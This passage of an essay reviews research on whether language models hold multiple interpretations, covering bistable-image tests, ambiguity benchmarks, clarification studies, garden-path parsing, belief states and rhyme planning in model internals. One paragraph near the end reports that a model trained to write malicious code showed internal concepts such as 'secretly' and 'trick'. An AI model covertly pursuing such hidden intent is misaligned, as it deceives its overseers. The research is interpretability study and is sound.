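| Alternating unprompted | Duck, rabbit, duck, while the picture stays the same and nobody asks | Yes, but his own design has no mechanism for it either |

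LeCun wrote that language models cannot explore multiple interpretations. The fairest tests of this claim are listing readings and switching between them, since giving a single reading involves no exploration. Unprompted alternation, which people experience with the Necker cube and psychologists call multistability, may have little to do with reasoning. According to *Perceptual multistability* (2025), researchers have studied it even in fruit flies and fish. Exploring a reading presumably also means working out what follows from it, not just naming it.

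### The 2024 study of bistable pictures

A vision-language model is a language model with an extra component that turns a picture into vectors, which the model processes alongside the text. Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, tested nine such models and three versions of CLIP, a system that only scores how well a caption fits a picture. They collected 29 pictures that can each be seen in two ways, including versions of the Necker cube, the duck-rabbit, a woman who looks either young or old, and the Rubin vase, whose outline also forms two faces. They made 116 altered versions of each picture and rotated the pictures in steps of ten degrees. In one test they compared the probabilities that a model gave to two labels, such as "duck" and "rabbit". In another they asked the generative models to describe the picture.

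Most models clearly favoured one interpretation. On average they favoured the two faces over the vase, the cube seen from above over the cube seen from below, and the duck over the rabbit, but they were split between the young woman and the old one. Changing the brightness or tint had little effect on most models, while rotation had a much larger effect.

These preferences may have depended more on the labels than on the pictures. Most models' preferences were similar even when a full-strength tint left the image monochrome. When Panagopoulou and colleagues replaced the label "beggar" with the rarer word "panhandler", the models' preferences shifted sharply towards that picture's other reading, a grimacing face. Two models that were trained on the same pictures but contained different language models sometimes had almost opposite preferences.

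The models' preferences also often differed from those of three students, who said which reading of each picture they saw first. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, 70 people looked at eight versions of the Rubin vase and favoured the vase in two, but the models did not favour it in either of those two.

When the models described the pictures freely, most mentioned only one reading. The main exception was a picture of a tree whose outline also forms a lion and a gorilla. Models usually named the tree and at least one animal, but these can appear together in an ordinary scene, so the models may just have been listing objects in one scene.

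Neither test asked a model for a second reading, so the study provides little evidence about switching on request. Panagopoulou and colleagues remark that spontaneous switching is hard to reproduce because the models take in a static image at a single point in time. They used the altered pictures as a rough substitute for the passing of time, and suggest trying models that process video. The altered pictures are a weak substitute because people switch while the picture stays the same, whereas a model that changed its answer for a darker picture would only be responding to a different input.

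### New duck-rabbits in 2026

In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) added new figures that could not have been in any model's training data. (MLLMs are multimodal large language models, which take in pictures as well as text.) An image generator produced 100 drawings, each meant to look like a duck at one angle and a rabbit after a quarter turn. GPT-5-nano, which was not under test, named the animal five times at each angle. Takatsuki and colleagues kept the 50 drawings for which at least four of the five answers were right at each angle. As controls, they made matching pictures with a duck and a rabbit side by side, and others with only one of the animals.

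They tested five models of the LLaVA family, which all use the same type of vision component, and four models from other families. The standard instruction was "List every animal in the image, each in one word", and the answer had to begin with "I see a". They then tried to shift the answer in three ways:

- **Rotation.** They turned each picture by small steps. Depending on the model, 37 to 44 of the 50 new drawings changed from duck to rabbit at a clear angle, as happens with people. The side-by-side pictures showed no such reversal.
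- **A red circle.** A circle near the duck's beak in the classic drawing made "duck" more likely, and one near the rabbit's mouth made "rabbit" more likely. In the LLaVA models, the map of these effects resembled a published map of where people look when they see each animal. The other four models matched it less consistently.
- **Words.** Hints such as "It starts with 'r'" or "It's Easter" made "rabbit" more likely. The first kind worked better.

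The single-animal pictures test whether a model simply says whatever a hint suggests. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, hints about the first letter raised the probability of the suggested animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 on the ambiguous drawings, but only to between 0.03 and 0.05 on pictures of the other animal. Given a picture of a rabbit and the letter "d", the model's probabilities shifted towards "deer", "dog" and "donkey" rather than "duck". So the hints brought out a reading that the picture supported. This is close to switching readings on request, but each hint came in a separate run, and no model had to give up a reading it had already stated.

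The models rarely listed both readings, even though the instruction asked for every animal. Takatsuki and colleagues collected each model's most probable continuations and measured how much of their probability went to those naming more than one animal. They also asked how many objects the picture contained. Here are the results for two of the models:

| Picture | LLaVA-1.5-7B: probability of answering "1 object" | LLaVA-1.5-7B: share naming several animals | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B: probability of answering "1 object" | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B: share naming several animals |
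|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic duck-rabbit | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| New duck-rabbits | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Raven-bear | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Duck and rabbit side by side | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

In the raven-bear picture, one animal is the figure and the other is the background. LLaVA-1.5-7B often named both, but it also tended to count two objects, so it was probably describing two animals rather than two interpretations of one shape. Adding the sentence "There are two animals" to the instruction raised the share of answers naming several animals to between 37% and 56% in two models, though it hardly affected three others. This shows that at least some models give one reading by default, not because they are limited to one. But the same doubt applies to this result, because "a duck and a rabbit" is the wrong answer for a drawing of one animal that can be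 seen as either.

Takatsuki and colleagues also translated the models' hidden activations for each patch of the picture into words, as if they came from the last layer. They did this mainly in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Some patches gave "bird" and others "rabbit". When they set the activations for one animal's patches to zero, the probability of that animal in the answer fell almost to zero, so the model was using this information. The scores for both animals rose in the later layers and competed until the output. A single run therefore contained evidence for both readings, although the answer named only one. But evidence of a beak in one place and a rabbit's mouth in another does not amount to two complete interpretations, each with its own consequences.

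Rotation and the red circle changed the balance between bird patches and rabbit patches, whereas the verbal hints acted mostly on the text side. Changes in how the text positions searched the picture accounted for only about 3% of the hints' effect. The experimenters also copied the vector for one patch of a side-by-side picture into the run on an ambiguous drawing. For a few patches, this made the model more likely both to count two objects and to continue with "and" after the first animal. Counting one object may therefore be part of why the models name one animal, although in one of the five LLaVA models some patches affected the "and" without much affecting the count.

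Takatsuki and colleagues tested no human participants, so their comparison with people relies on earlier published experiments. It also covers only what people and models report. Takatsuki and colleagues say that a model which changes its answer after a new prompt or a new random sample has not switched perceptually. They suggest studying models that can crop or zoom into a picture, since these gather new visual evidence. The nine models were small, with at most 13 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models of 2026.

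### Repeated samples and famous figures

Suppose someone asks a model 100 times what the duck-rabbit picture shows, and it answers "duck" 60 times and "rabbit" 40 times. The runs differ only in the random choice of tokens. The split shows that the model gives some probability to both readings, but not that any run compared them. A model that had learned that 60% of captions for such shapes say "duck" would give the same split. Even if the model reasons in writing before it answers, 60 runs might consider only a duck and 40 only a rabbit. If the model answered "duck" all 100 times, that wouldn't prove it ignored the rabbit, since it might have considered both readings each time and found the duck more likely.

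An answer that names both readings in one run is better evidence, but the duck-rabbit has been famous since the nineteenth century, and writing about it usually mentions both animals. A model that recognises the drawing can recall both names without interpreting the lines. Takatsuki and colleagues cite experiments in which models reported illusions in pictures that only resembled well-known illusions. None of the models they tested identified the classic drawing as an illusion when asked to describe it, but larger models may well do so. Their new drawings only partly solve the problem, because they still use the famous pair of duck and rabbit, and a model could associate them with the classic drawing.

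A better test would use new figures with unfamiliar pairs of readings, such as a kettle and a swan. The experimenter would mix them with equally odd drawings that have only one reading, and with lookalikes of the duck-rabbit that show only a duck. The model would have to give every reading it finds in a single answer, each with a detail that depends on the reading, such as which way the thing faces or what a particular curve represents. A model relying on recall would miss the new pairs and report rabbits in the lookalikes. A model that routinely offers a second reading would do so for the unambiguous drawings too. If the model got both readings and their details right, at least one run must have worked with both. To test switching, the experimenter could add a clue that rules out the first reading and ask about the same curve again. Neither picture study did this.

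### AmbiEnt

Sentences make it easier to test whether a model can infer what follows from each reading. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced AmbiEnt, a benchmark of 1,645 pairs of sentences. The task is to decide whether the first sentence in a pair makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. About 35% of the pairs have more than one right answer because one of the sentences is ambiguous. For example, one pair is "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car" and "The cat was not hit by a car." The second sentence is false if the speaker of the first is breaking bad news, but it may or may not be true if the speaker is worried about the cat.

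Liu and colleagues first asked models to rewrite each ambiguous sentence once for each reading and to say what followed from each. GPT-4, the best model, succeeded on 32% of the items according to human judges, who accepted about 90% of the dataset's own rewrites. They also had the models judge true-or-false statements, for example that a sentence "may mean" or "can only mean" a certain thing. GPT-4 got 63% right, where guessing gives 50%. It contradicted itself on 76% of the pairs of readings, agreeing that the sentence might mean either, but also that it could only mean the first and that it could only mean the second.

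The remaining test looked at probabilities instead of explicit answers. Let a be the ambiguous sentence and d a version that allows only one of its readings. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 continuations c of d and averaged the quantity

log P(c | d) − log P(c | a)

This measures how much less the model expects those continuations after the ambiguous sentence. If a model's predictions were an exact mixture of two readings with equal weight, P(c | a) would be at least half of P(c | d), so the average could not exceed log 2, or about 0.69. Liu and colleagues instead checked whether the average was smaller for every true reading than for a distractor, made by changing one noun in the original sentence.

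FLAN-T5 passed this check on 81% of the items and three other models passed on 69% to 76%, where chance is about 33%. But FLAN-T5 had not rewritten any of the items correctly. So a model can assign probability to the continuations of several readings, as a perfect next-token predictor must in theory, without being able to state those readings. The measure is imprecise because the continuations may have differed in style as well as meaning. Liu and colleagues could not apply it to GPT-4 because they had no access to its probabilities.

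### Recognising ambiguity and asking about it

The AmbiEnt scores are from older models, and newer ones do better on some tests of this kind. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 88% of the ambiguity types GPT-5.1 identified were correct, as were 92% of those Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified. But the models were given a list of possible types and told that each task contained exactly three. Without such help, models have trouble telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones. *Correct-Detect* (2025) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on pronoun ambiguity. With one prompt, o3 detected 73% of the ambiguous cases but answered only 42% of the clear ones correctly. Another prompt raised detection to 84% but lowered accuracy on the clear cases to 36%.

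A model's explicit judgments may understate what it represents. In *Trick or Neat* (2025), most models performed poorly when asked whether a sentence was ambiguous, and some tended to answer "yes" regardless. Yet probes trained on their hidden activations reliably distinguished ambiguous sentences from clear ones. A probe shows only that the information is present, so the models may not have used it.

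A direct answer to an ambiguous question is poor evidence that a model has missed the other reading, because the model may recognise the ambiguity when asked about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models, up to GPT-4.1, questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked to judge the questions, most models recognised many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When asked simply to answer, the models almost always did, and none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suspect that training rewards direct answers. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people in a cooperative task also seldom queried ambiguous references and preferred to act on an assumption, while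 language models sometimes asked for clarification.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in conversation with a simulated user who had one reading in mind and corrected the model if it assumed the wrong one. With no special instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 usually answered straight away. On a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation. Telling it to ask for clarification whenever a question was ambiguous reduced this to 0.28, but it then asked many irrelevant questions, and the number it repeated rose from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation.

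The corrections also test whether the model can switch readings. Without the instruction to ask, GPT-5.4 reached the right answer in 63% of these conversations, but only 32% were free of wrong assumptions and needless questions, so it often recovered after starting with the wrong reading. However, the user had told it which reading was right, so it did not have to find the alternative itself.

### Listing the readings in one answer

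Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to list the interpretations of an ambiguous request in a single response and answer each one. For example, a request to a database for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million leaves open whether the budget applies to the horror films, so the model had to write a database query for each interpretation. The model received a higher reward for covering more of the valid answers to an ambiguous request and for adding fewer spurious answers to a clear one. The training data contained the correct answers but did not spell out the interpretations.

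The model was Qwen3 4B, a small autoregressive model with four billion weights. Training raised the share of ambiguous test requests for which it found all the valid answers from 3.8% to 74.1%. A model with 235 billion weights, given the same instructions but not this training, reached 18.3%. The trained model also found all the answers for 49.1% of the requests in another benchmark, which had more complicated databases and was not used in training. However, it still treats some clear questions as ambiguous. In a separate test with questions about a passage of text, only 41% of the answers it gave to clear questions were right, about the same as before training.

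Saparina and Lapata also found that sampling several separate responses did not recover the different interpretations. When the model writes the interpretations one after another in a single response, each depends on those already written, which helps the model avoid repetition. Longer reasoning alone did not have this effect, and the reasoning versions of Qwen3 often kept to a single interpretation.

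This result is hard to reconcile with the word "precludes". The model has no designed latent variable, yet it lists several interpretations of an unfamiliar request and works out a different query for each. The requests are not famous illusions, so the model is probably not recalling the answers. A defender of LeCun could call the written list a latent variable, but only in the wider sense of the term. We can't tell from the list whether the model already represented the second interpretation while it was writing the first.

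## Experiments on model internals: parallel readings and planned words

Researchers have searched the hidden activations of trained models for a second interpretation that the model hasn't yet written down, and for a rhyming word before the model starts the line that ends with it. They have good evidence that two readings of a sentence can be active at the same time, and that one commercial model had candidate rhymes ready before it started a line of verse. They disagree about how many models prepare words this way, partly because they use different tests for planning.

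### Probes and interventions

Suppose an experimenter records a model's activations at the end of the first line of a thousand couplets and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them the word that will end the second line. If the probe does well on new couplets, the activations contain information about the coming rhyme, but the model may never use it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, although counting in twos takes no planning. The first line of a couplet also narrows down the rhyme, so any trace of the words "grab it" in the activations would help a probe predict "rabbit", even if the model had not planned that word.

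An intervention changes a model's activations during a run. The experimenter may set some of them to zero, add a vector to them (steering), or overwrite them with activations from a run on a different text (activation patching). If the output changes as predicted, and random changes of the same kind have no such effect, then the altered activations affect the output. Interventions give stronger evidence than probes, but they can still mislead. Altering the activations at a word may change the model's record of what it has read rather than a plan. And if the model keeps the same information in two places, altering one may not change the output.

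Single neurons are hard to interpret because each often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given text. A sparse autoencoder does this for the activations themselves, while a transcoder also imitates part of a layer's calculation. People label a feature by looking at the texts on which its value is highest, so one might stand for the word "rabbit" and another for the object of a verb.

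### Two parses at the same time

Garden-path sentences lead readers to one interpretation and then force them to adopt another. Most people who read "After the politician signed the bill" assume that the politician signed the bill. If the next word is "was", the bill must be the subject of a new clause, and they have to reinterpret what they have read. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) analysed how Pythia-70m, which has only 70 million weights, and the larger Gemma-2-2b process 48 of these sentences, cut off at the ambiguous point. Half were like the politician example, and half were like "The guitarist knew the song", which could end there or continue with "was too long".

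If a model assigns a high probability to a comma after "bill", it has probably parsed the bill as the object of "signed", while a high probability for "was" suggests that it has parsed the bill as the subject of the next clause. Hanna and Mueller looked for the features in Pythia-70m that most affected the difference between these two probabilities, and labelled 65 for the politician sentences and 155 for the guitarist sentences. Most respond to a single word. One of these responds to "the" and shifts the model's preference, although "the" should have no bearing on the parse. But the later layers also contain features for grammatical objects, for subjects, and for places where a subordinate clause could end. The clause-end feature distinguishes the two parses because the clause ends at "bill" in one and at "signed" in the other.

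They then changed these features to see whether the model uses them. At "bill", they turned the subject features up and the object features off, and moved the clause-end signal from "bill" back to "signed". This reversed the model's usual preference for the parse in which the politician signed the bill. Changing the same number of random features did nothing. So the model's choice of the next word depends on both grammar and some irrelevant cues.

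When Hanna and Mueller ran the model on ambiguous sentences without intervening, on average more than half of the features for each parse were active. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least some sentences activated features for both parses. A separate probe, trained to read grammatical relations from the activations, assigned moderate probability to both parses in every layer but the last. These results are better evidence of parallel readings than a split between repeated samples, because both readings appear within one run.

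Representing both readings still falls short of exploring them. Hanna and Mueller distinguish representing an ambiguity from recognising it, and leave open whether the models have any mechanism that treats the two parses as mutually exclusive. They also tested whether a model goes back to its parse when asked about the sentence. For example, after "The boy fed the chicken smiled", the question was "Did the boy feed the chicken?" The answer is no, because someone else fed him. Pythia-70m could not answer such questions, but Gemma-2-2b got 83% right for the guitarist type and 71% for the politician type, where guessing gives 50%.

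Gemma-2-2b hardly used its earlier parse to answer the questions. The features behind its answers had no overlap with the parsing features for one type of sentence and 0.2% overlap for the other, and changing the parsing features barely affected its accuracy. Many of the most influential features simply favoured "Yes", and often responded to phrases such as "Of course". LeCun wants a machine to work out what follows from an interpretation, but this model computed two interpretations to predict one word and then made little use of them. Both models are very small by current standards, though, and the features that Hanna and Mueller labelled are an incomplete account even of Pythia-70m. On a measure where 1 means that the features fully reproduce the model's preference, they scored 0.20 for the guitarist sentences and 3.48 for the politician ones.

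### Belief states about a hidden process

The garden-path features show that two readings are active, but not whether the model gives each the right weight. No one knows exactly what probability a perfect reader would give to each parse of a sentence about a politician. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on artificial strings for which they could calculate the right probabilities. (The residual stream is the vector at each position that every layer reads and adds to.)

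The strings came from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. The transformer sees only the symbols. An ideal observer who knows the machine updates its belief, the posterior over the hidden states, after each symbol x:

new belief in state j = Σ (old belief in state i) × P(emit x and move to j | i) / P(x)

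The sum runs over all states i. The paper's introductory example is a machine that repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. Suppose that an observer arrives partway through and sees two symbols:

| Symbols seen | What the observer can infer | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the symbol after that is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | The random bit comes next | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next, with equal probability | 50% | 25% |

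The next-symbol prediction is the same in both rows, but the beliefs differ, and this difference affects the prediction one symbol later. The marginalisation identity implies that a perfect predictor behaves as if it had the right belief, but not that anyone can read that belief from its activations.

The main experiment used a process with three hidden states and the symbols A, B and C. A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. When Shai and colleagues plotted the belief that each possible string leads to, the points formed a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. They then fitted a linear map from the trained network's 64-dimensional activations to the three probabilities. The mapped activations formed nearly the same fractal.

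A flexible enough fit can find patterns that aren't there, so Shai and colleagues ran controls. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and applied it to the other 80%. It emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each string had the wrong one, the fit collapsed to a blob in the middle of the triangle.

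In the table above, two different beliefs lead to the same next-symbol prediction. A second process has many such cases among its 36 possible beliefs. It emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. The distances between the network's activations closely matched the distances between the beliefs (R² = 0.95), but poorly matched the distances between the next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). If the network had stored only what it needed for the next symbol, beliefs with the same prediction would have had the same activations. The beliefs were spread over several layers and were not all readable in the last one. Shai and colleagues expected this, because the last layer only has to predict the next symbol.

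These activations are the nearest thing in this literature to the posterior over z in LeCun's framework, and nobody designed them. But the linear map is a probe, so the fit does not show how the network uses the beliefs. The processes also have only a handful of hidden states, whereas no one has a list of the hidden causes of ordinary English against which to check a language model. Even artificial data may not have a finite list of hidden causes. The *Simplex Progress Report July 2025* (2025) describes networks trained on processes that an ordinary machine could generate only with infinitely many hidden states. These networks represented a more general kind of belief state instead of probabilities over a list of hidden states.

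### "Rabbit" and "habit"

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from a rhyming couplet completed by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to trace which features activated which others as the model produced a given word. Asked to continue a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

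Lindsey and colleagues found that the features that led to "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for rhyming sounds, and these had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise. It could have produced the rhyme by writing a plausible line about hunger and choosing a rhyming word only when it reached the end.

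They tested this by changing the features at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "a powerful habit". When they injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model could end the line with "green", although that spoiled the rhyme. The same change had no effect at any other token. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word, either "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time.

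The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped to produce "like" in a line that compares hunger to a rabbit. Without the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that suited "habit". An injected word could reshape the whole line. After "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", the model wrote "And all the world is wet and green". One injection of "rabbit" produced a line that ended with "a timid hare", so the features may represent something about the animal as well as the word.

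The model also held "rabbit" and "habit" as alternatives at the same time. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model use "habit" instead, so "habit" could affect the output as well as be detected in the activations. This goes further than the garden-path result because each candidate led to a different line, not just a different next word.

Lindsey and colleagues report that they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model did not always plan. Their tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published cases from among these successes. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

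### Rhymes in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tried a simpler method on 23 publicly downloadable models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They chose ten families of rhyming words, such as those ending in "-ight", and had another model write 105 first lines for each. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight", they took the average activations at the end of the "-ight" lines, subtracted the average for the "-ing" lines, multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result at a single token of a new "-ing" line.

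After the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", the model Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward a different rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one, and only the models that were worst at rhyming did much worse.

Maar and colleagues also tested whether the words in the middle of a line lead up to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. The input no longer contained the word to rhyme with, yet every model produced a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the models had written the line under steering, they produced a word from the new rhyme family at a similar rate. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is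 a universal mechanism, present even in models with a billion weights.

Hanna and Ameisen, working with Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights, came to a more cautious view. They say that a model engages in latent planning only if an internal representation meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to output a particular word or concept more than one token later.
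- **Backward planning.** It also causes the model to write a context that suits that word or concept.

For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already have a representation of "Austin" that causes it to write "Austin" later. But it would write "is" first, whatever the capital was, so this is forward planning without backward planning.

The simplest case of both is the choice between "a" and "an". Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-weight model chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. The two smallest models always chose "a", and among those in between, the larger ones did better. When Hanna and Ameisen turned off the features for the planned noun, the models that had chosen "an" did so less often. When they multiplied those features by five in cases the models had got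 wrong, "an" became much more likely. Neither change had much effect on "a", which is more common and so needs less planning. Smaller models sometimes worked out the coming word but failed to prepare for it, writing that there "are 1 dog" left.

Couplets require the model to look further ahead, and there the Qwen-3 models showed little backward planning. They mostly began the second line without preparing for the rhyme. Near the end of the line, features that detect the end of a line of verse made the model attend back to the first line and fetch the rhyming sound. Hanna and Ameisen steered the rhyme features at the end of the first line towards a new sound, and the larger models produced it about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for normal rhymes. This showed forward planning, but the steered lines did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original lines did. In a minority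 of couplets, the larger models had features for a specific upcoming word, and these features shaped a short phrase, such as "in the night".

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B. It answered with a rhyming line, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". But the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised the rhyme.

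The same model sometimes did plan when it wrote computer code, though it switched between planning and improvising even within a single program. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each, which the model did by adding an instruction containing the number 1 (programmers count from 0). A feature for that "1" was already active when the model wrote the comma before the instruction. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests.

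Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used probes and patching on 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family and in smaller Gemma-3 models, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word clearly better than a probe one token later. The rhyme word was on average eight tokens away, and in ordinary prose a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so the predictability of text alone does not explain the result.

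For the patching, they paired first lines that differed in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They replaced the activations at one position in the "fright" run with those from the "fear" run and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". Here are the results for four of the models when they replaced the activations in all layers at once:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word of line one | New rhyme after patching the line break |
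|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, its rate peaked at 0.63 in layer 33, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.78. The interval is wide because they used only five pairs of lines, and the rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. The last word's influence fell sharply around layer 30, as the line break's influence rose. Five attention heads, the units that move information between positions, accounted for about 90% of this effect.

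Ma and Rui's results show why relying on probes is risky. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, a probe can detect the coming rhyme at the line break, but overwriting that information has almost no effect on the rhyme the model writes.

### Why the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues found planning in all 23 of their models, while Ma and Rui found a planning site at the line break in only one of 14. Their measurements hardly conflict, and the disagreement is mostly about whether an effect at the last word of the first line counts as planning. In both studies, intervening at that word worked in most models, and intervening at the line break worked in Gemma-3-27B. Maar and colleagues also saw a strong effect at the line break in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Ma and Rui got the same pattern when they repeated their experiment on the largest model of each family with steering instead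 of patching.

There is good reason to doubt that it does, because the early activations at the word "fright" mainly encode that word. If an experimenter replaces them with those for "fear", the model may continue as if the word were "fear" and compute a rhyme only when one is needed. An effect at the line break is better evidence that the model has prepared something, because the line break has no word of its own to rhyme with. But even this effect could come from a copy of the rhyming sound. The five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B carry information from the last word to the line break, which is consistent with copying.

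Maar and colleagues, like Ma and Rui, counted any word with the right sound, whereas Lindsey and colleagues and Nainani and colleagues looked for features of a specific word. This difference also matters, because a model might keep the sound "-abit" available from the start of the line without having chosen between "rabbit" and "habit". Such a model would pass a test for the sound but fail one for the word.

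The tests of backward planning differ too. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the second line could lead to the rhyme, and they counted any result above chance as evidence. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer at its end while they compared the two versions of the second. This steering pushed the model towards the new rhyme, which could hide a small contribution from the words in between. Their test could therefore miss a weak tendency to write towards the rhyme that Maar and colleagues' test would detect. The tests of articles differ in a similar way. Maar and colleagues found that steering shifted the proportions of "a" and "an" in all 23 models, but shifting the proportions is easier than getting a model to produce the right article.

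A negative result at one position doesn't rule out planning either. Maar and colleagues suggest that steering the line break is less effective than steering the last word because some information goes directly from the last word to later tokens. Transcoders also find only some of a model's features, and Hanna and Ameisen estimate that their rule for finding rhyme features misses a fair number.

In nearly all of the open models, the rhyme stays available and influences the end of the line, and often some earlier words. Few have been shown to prepare it at the line break, so the results don't establish that planning is universal. Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only model for which there is good evidence that it chose specific words at the line break and composed the whole line to suit one of them. The planning features in Qwen-3 were more effective in larger models, so larger models may well plan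 more. But Llama-3.1-70B, the largest open model in these experiments, shows no causal effect at the line break, so size can't be the whole explanation.

### Concepts that a model doesn't write down

Planned rhymes are words that the model goes on to write, but in July 2026 *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reported a way to find words that a model could write but may never write. For each layer, the method measures how a small change in the activations would affect the probability of every word in the vocabulary, now or later in the text, and averages the results over a thousand prompts. Applying these averages to a particular activation gives a ranked list of the words it makes the model more likely to write.

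When the experimenters asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted to five. The lists included "halfway" and "done", which track its progress, as well as "thoughts" and "consciousness". So a model can keep one subject active while it writes about another. But these concepts aren't rival interpretations, since being halfway through a count doesn't exclude thinking about consciousness.

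The lists also seem to reveal something like intentions. When experimenters trained a model to write malicious code, its lists included "secretly" and "trick". Suppressing this whole class of representations left a model able to write fluently but made complex internal reasoning harder, so the model does use them. However, the method is approximate, and its basic form finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. A word such as "trick" might also mark a kind of behaviour without specifying any steps towards a goal.

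### Are these latent variables?

If a latent variable has to be designed into a model, none of these models has one. They are ordinary autoregressive transformers, and their representations of parses and rhymes developed in training. Under this definition, the results count against LeCun's claim that explicit latent variables are necessary, because a model can give weight to two readings at once, and prepare two candidates for the end of a line, without one.

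If hidden activations count as latent variables, the "rabbit" features are a strong candidate. They represent the end of a line that the model hasn't written yet, and changing them changes the line. They are also fairly abstract, as are the features for subjects and clause ends, which respond to a grammatical role rather than to particular words. The belief states look even more like LeCun's posterior, though the evidence for them comes from a probe. On this reading, he was wrong to say that language models lack abstract latent variables. But the experimenters, not the model, suppressed "rabbit" to see what would happen. None of these studies shows a model working through a line that ends in "rabbit" and one that ends in "habit", then comparing them for itself.

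These activations are not a chain of thought, which was the third candidate. The model did not write out "rabbit" and "habit" as options before it composed the line, and "habit" never appears in the text unless someone intervenes. A defender of LeCun therefore can't point to a written list of alternatives.

### From a planned rhyme to a search

LeCun's proposed machine would revise its plan until the predicted cost was low. Claude 3.5 Haiku does part of this when it writes a couplet. It considers more than one word for the end of the line, and the word it chooses affects the words leading up to it. There is no evidence that it predicts how each line would turn out, or that it drops a candidate because the resulting line is poor. When Lindsey and colleagues injected "green", the model wrote a fluent line leading to that word, even though it didn't rhyme. A system that checked its plan against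 the goal should have rejected "green", although a strong enough injection might override such a check.

A rhyme is also easy to plan. The end of the line is only about eight tokens away, and most rhyming words can end some sensible line, so the first candidate seldom leads to a dead end. A well-trained network could produce a good candidate in a single pass without trying any others, as in LeCun's amortised inference, where a network learns to reproduce the results of a search. Testing whether a language model can search requires problems in which the first plausible sequence of steps fails and the model has to find another.

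## Planning tests: whether language models find sequences of actions

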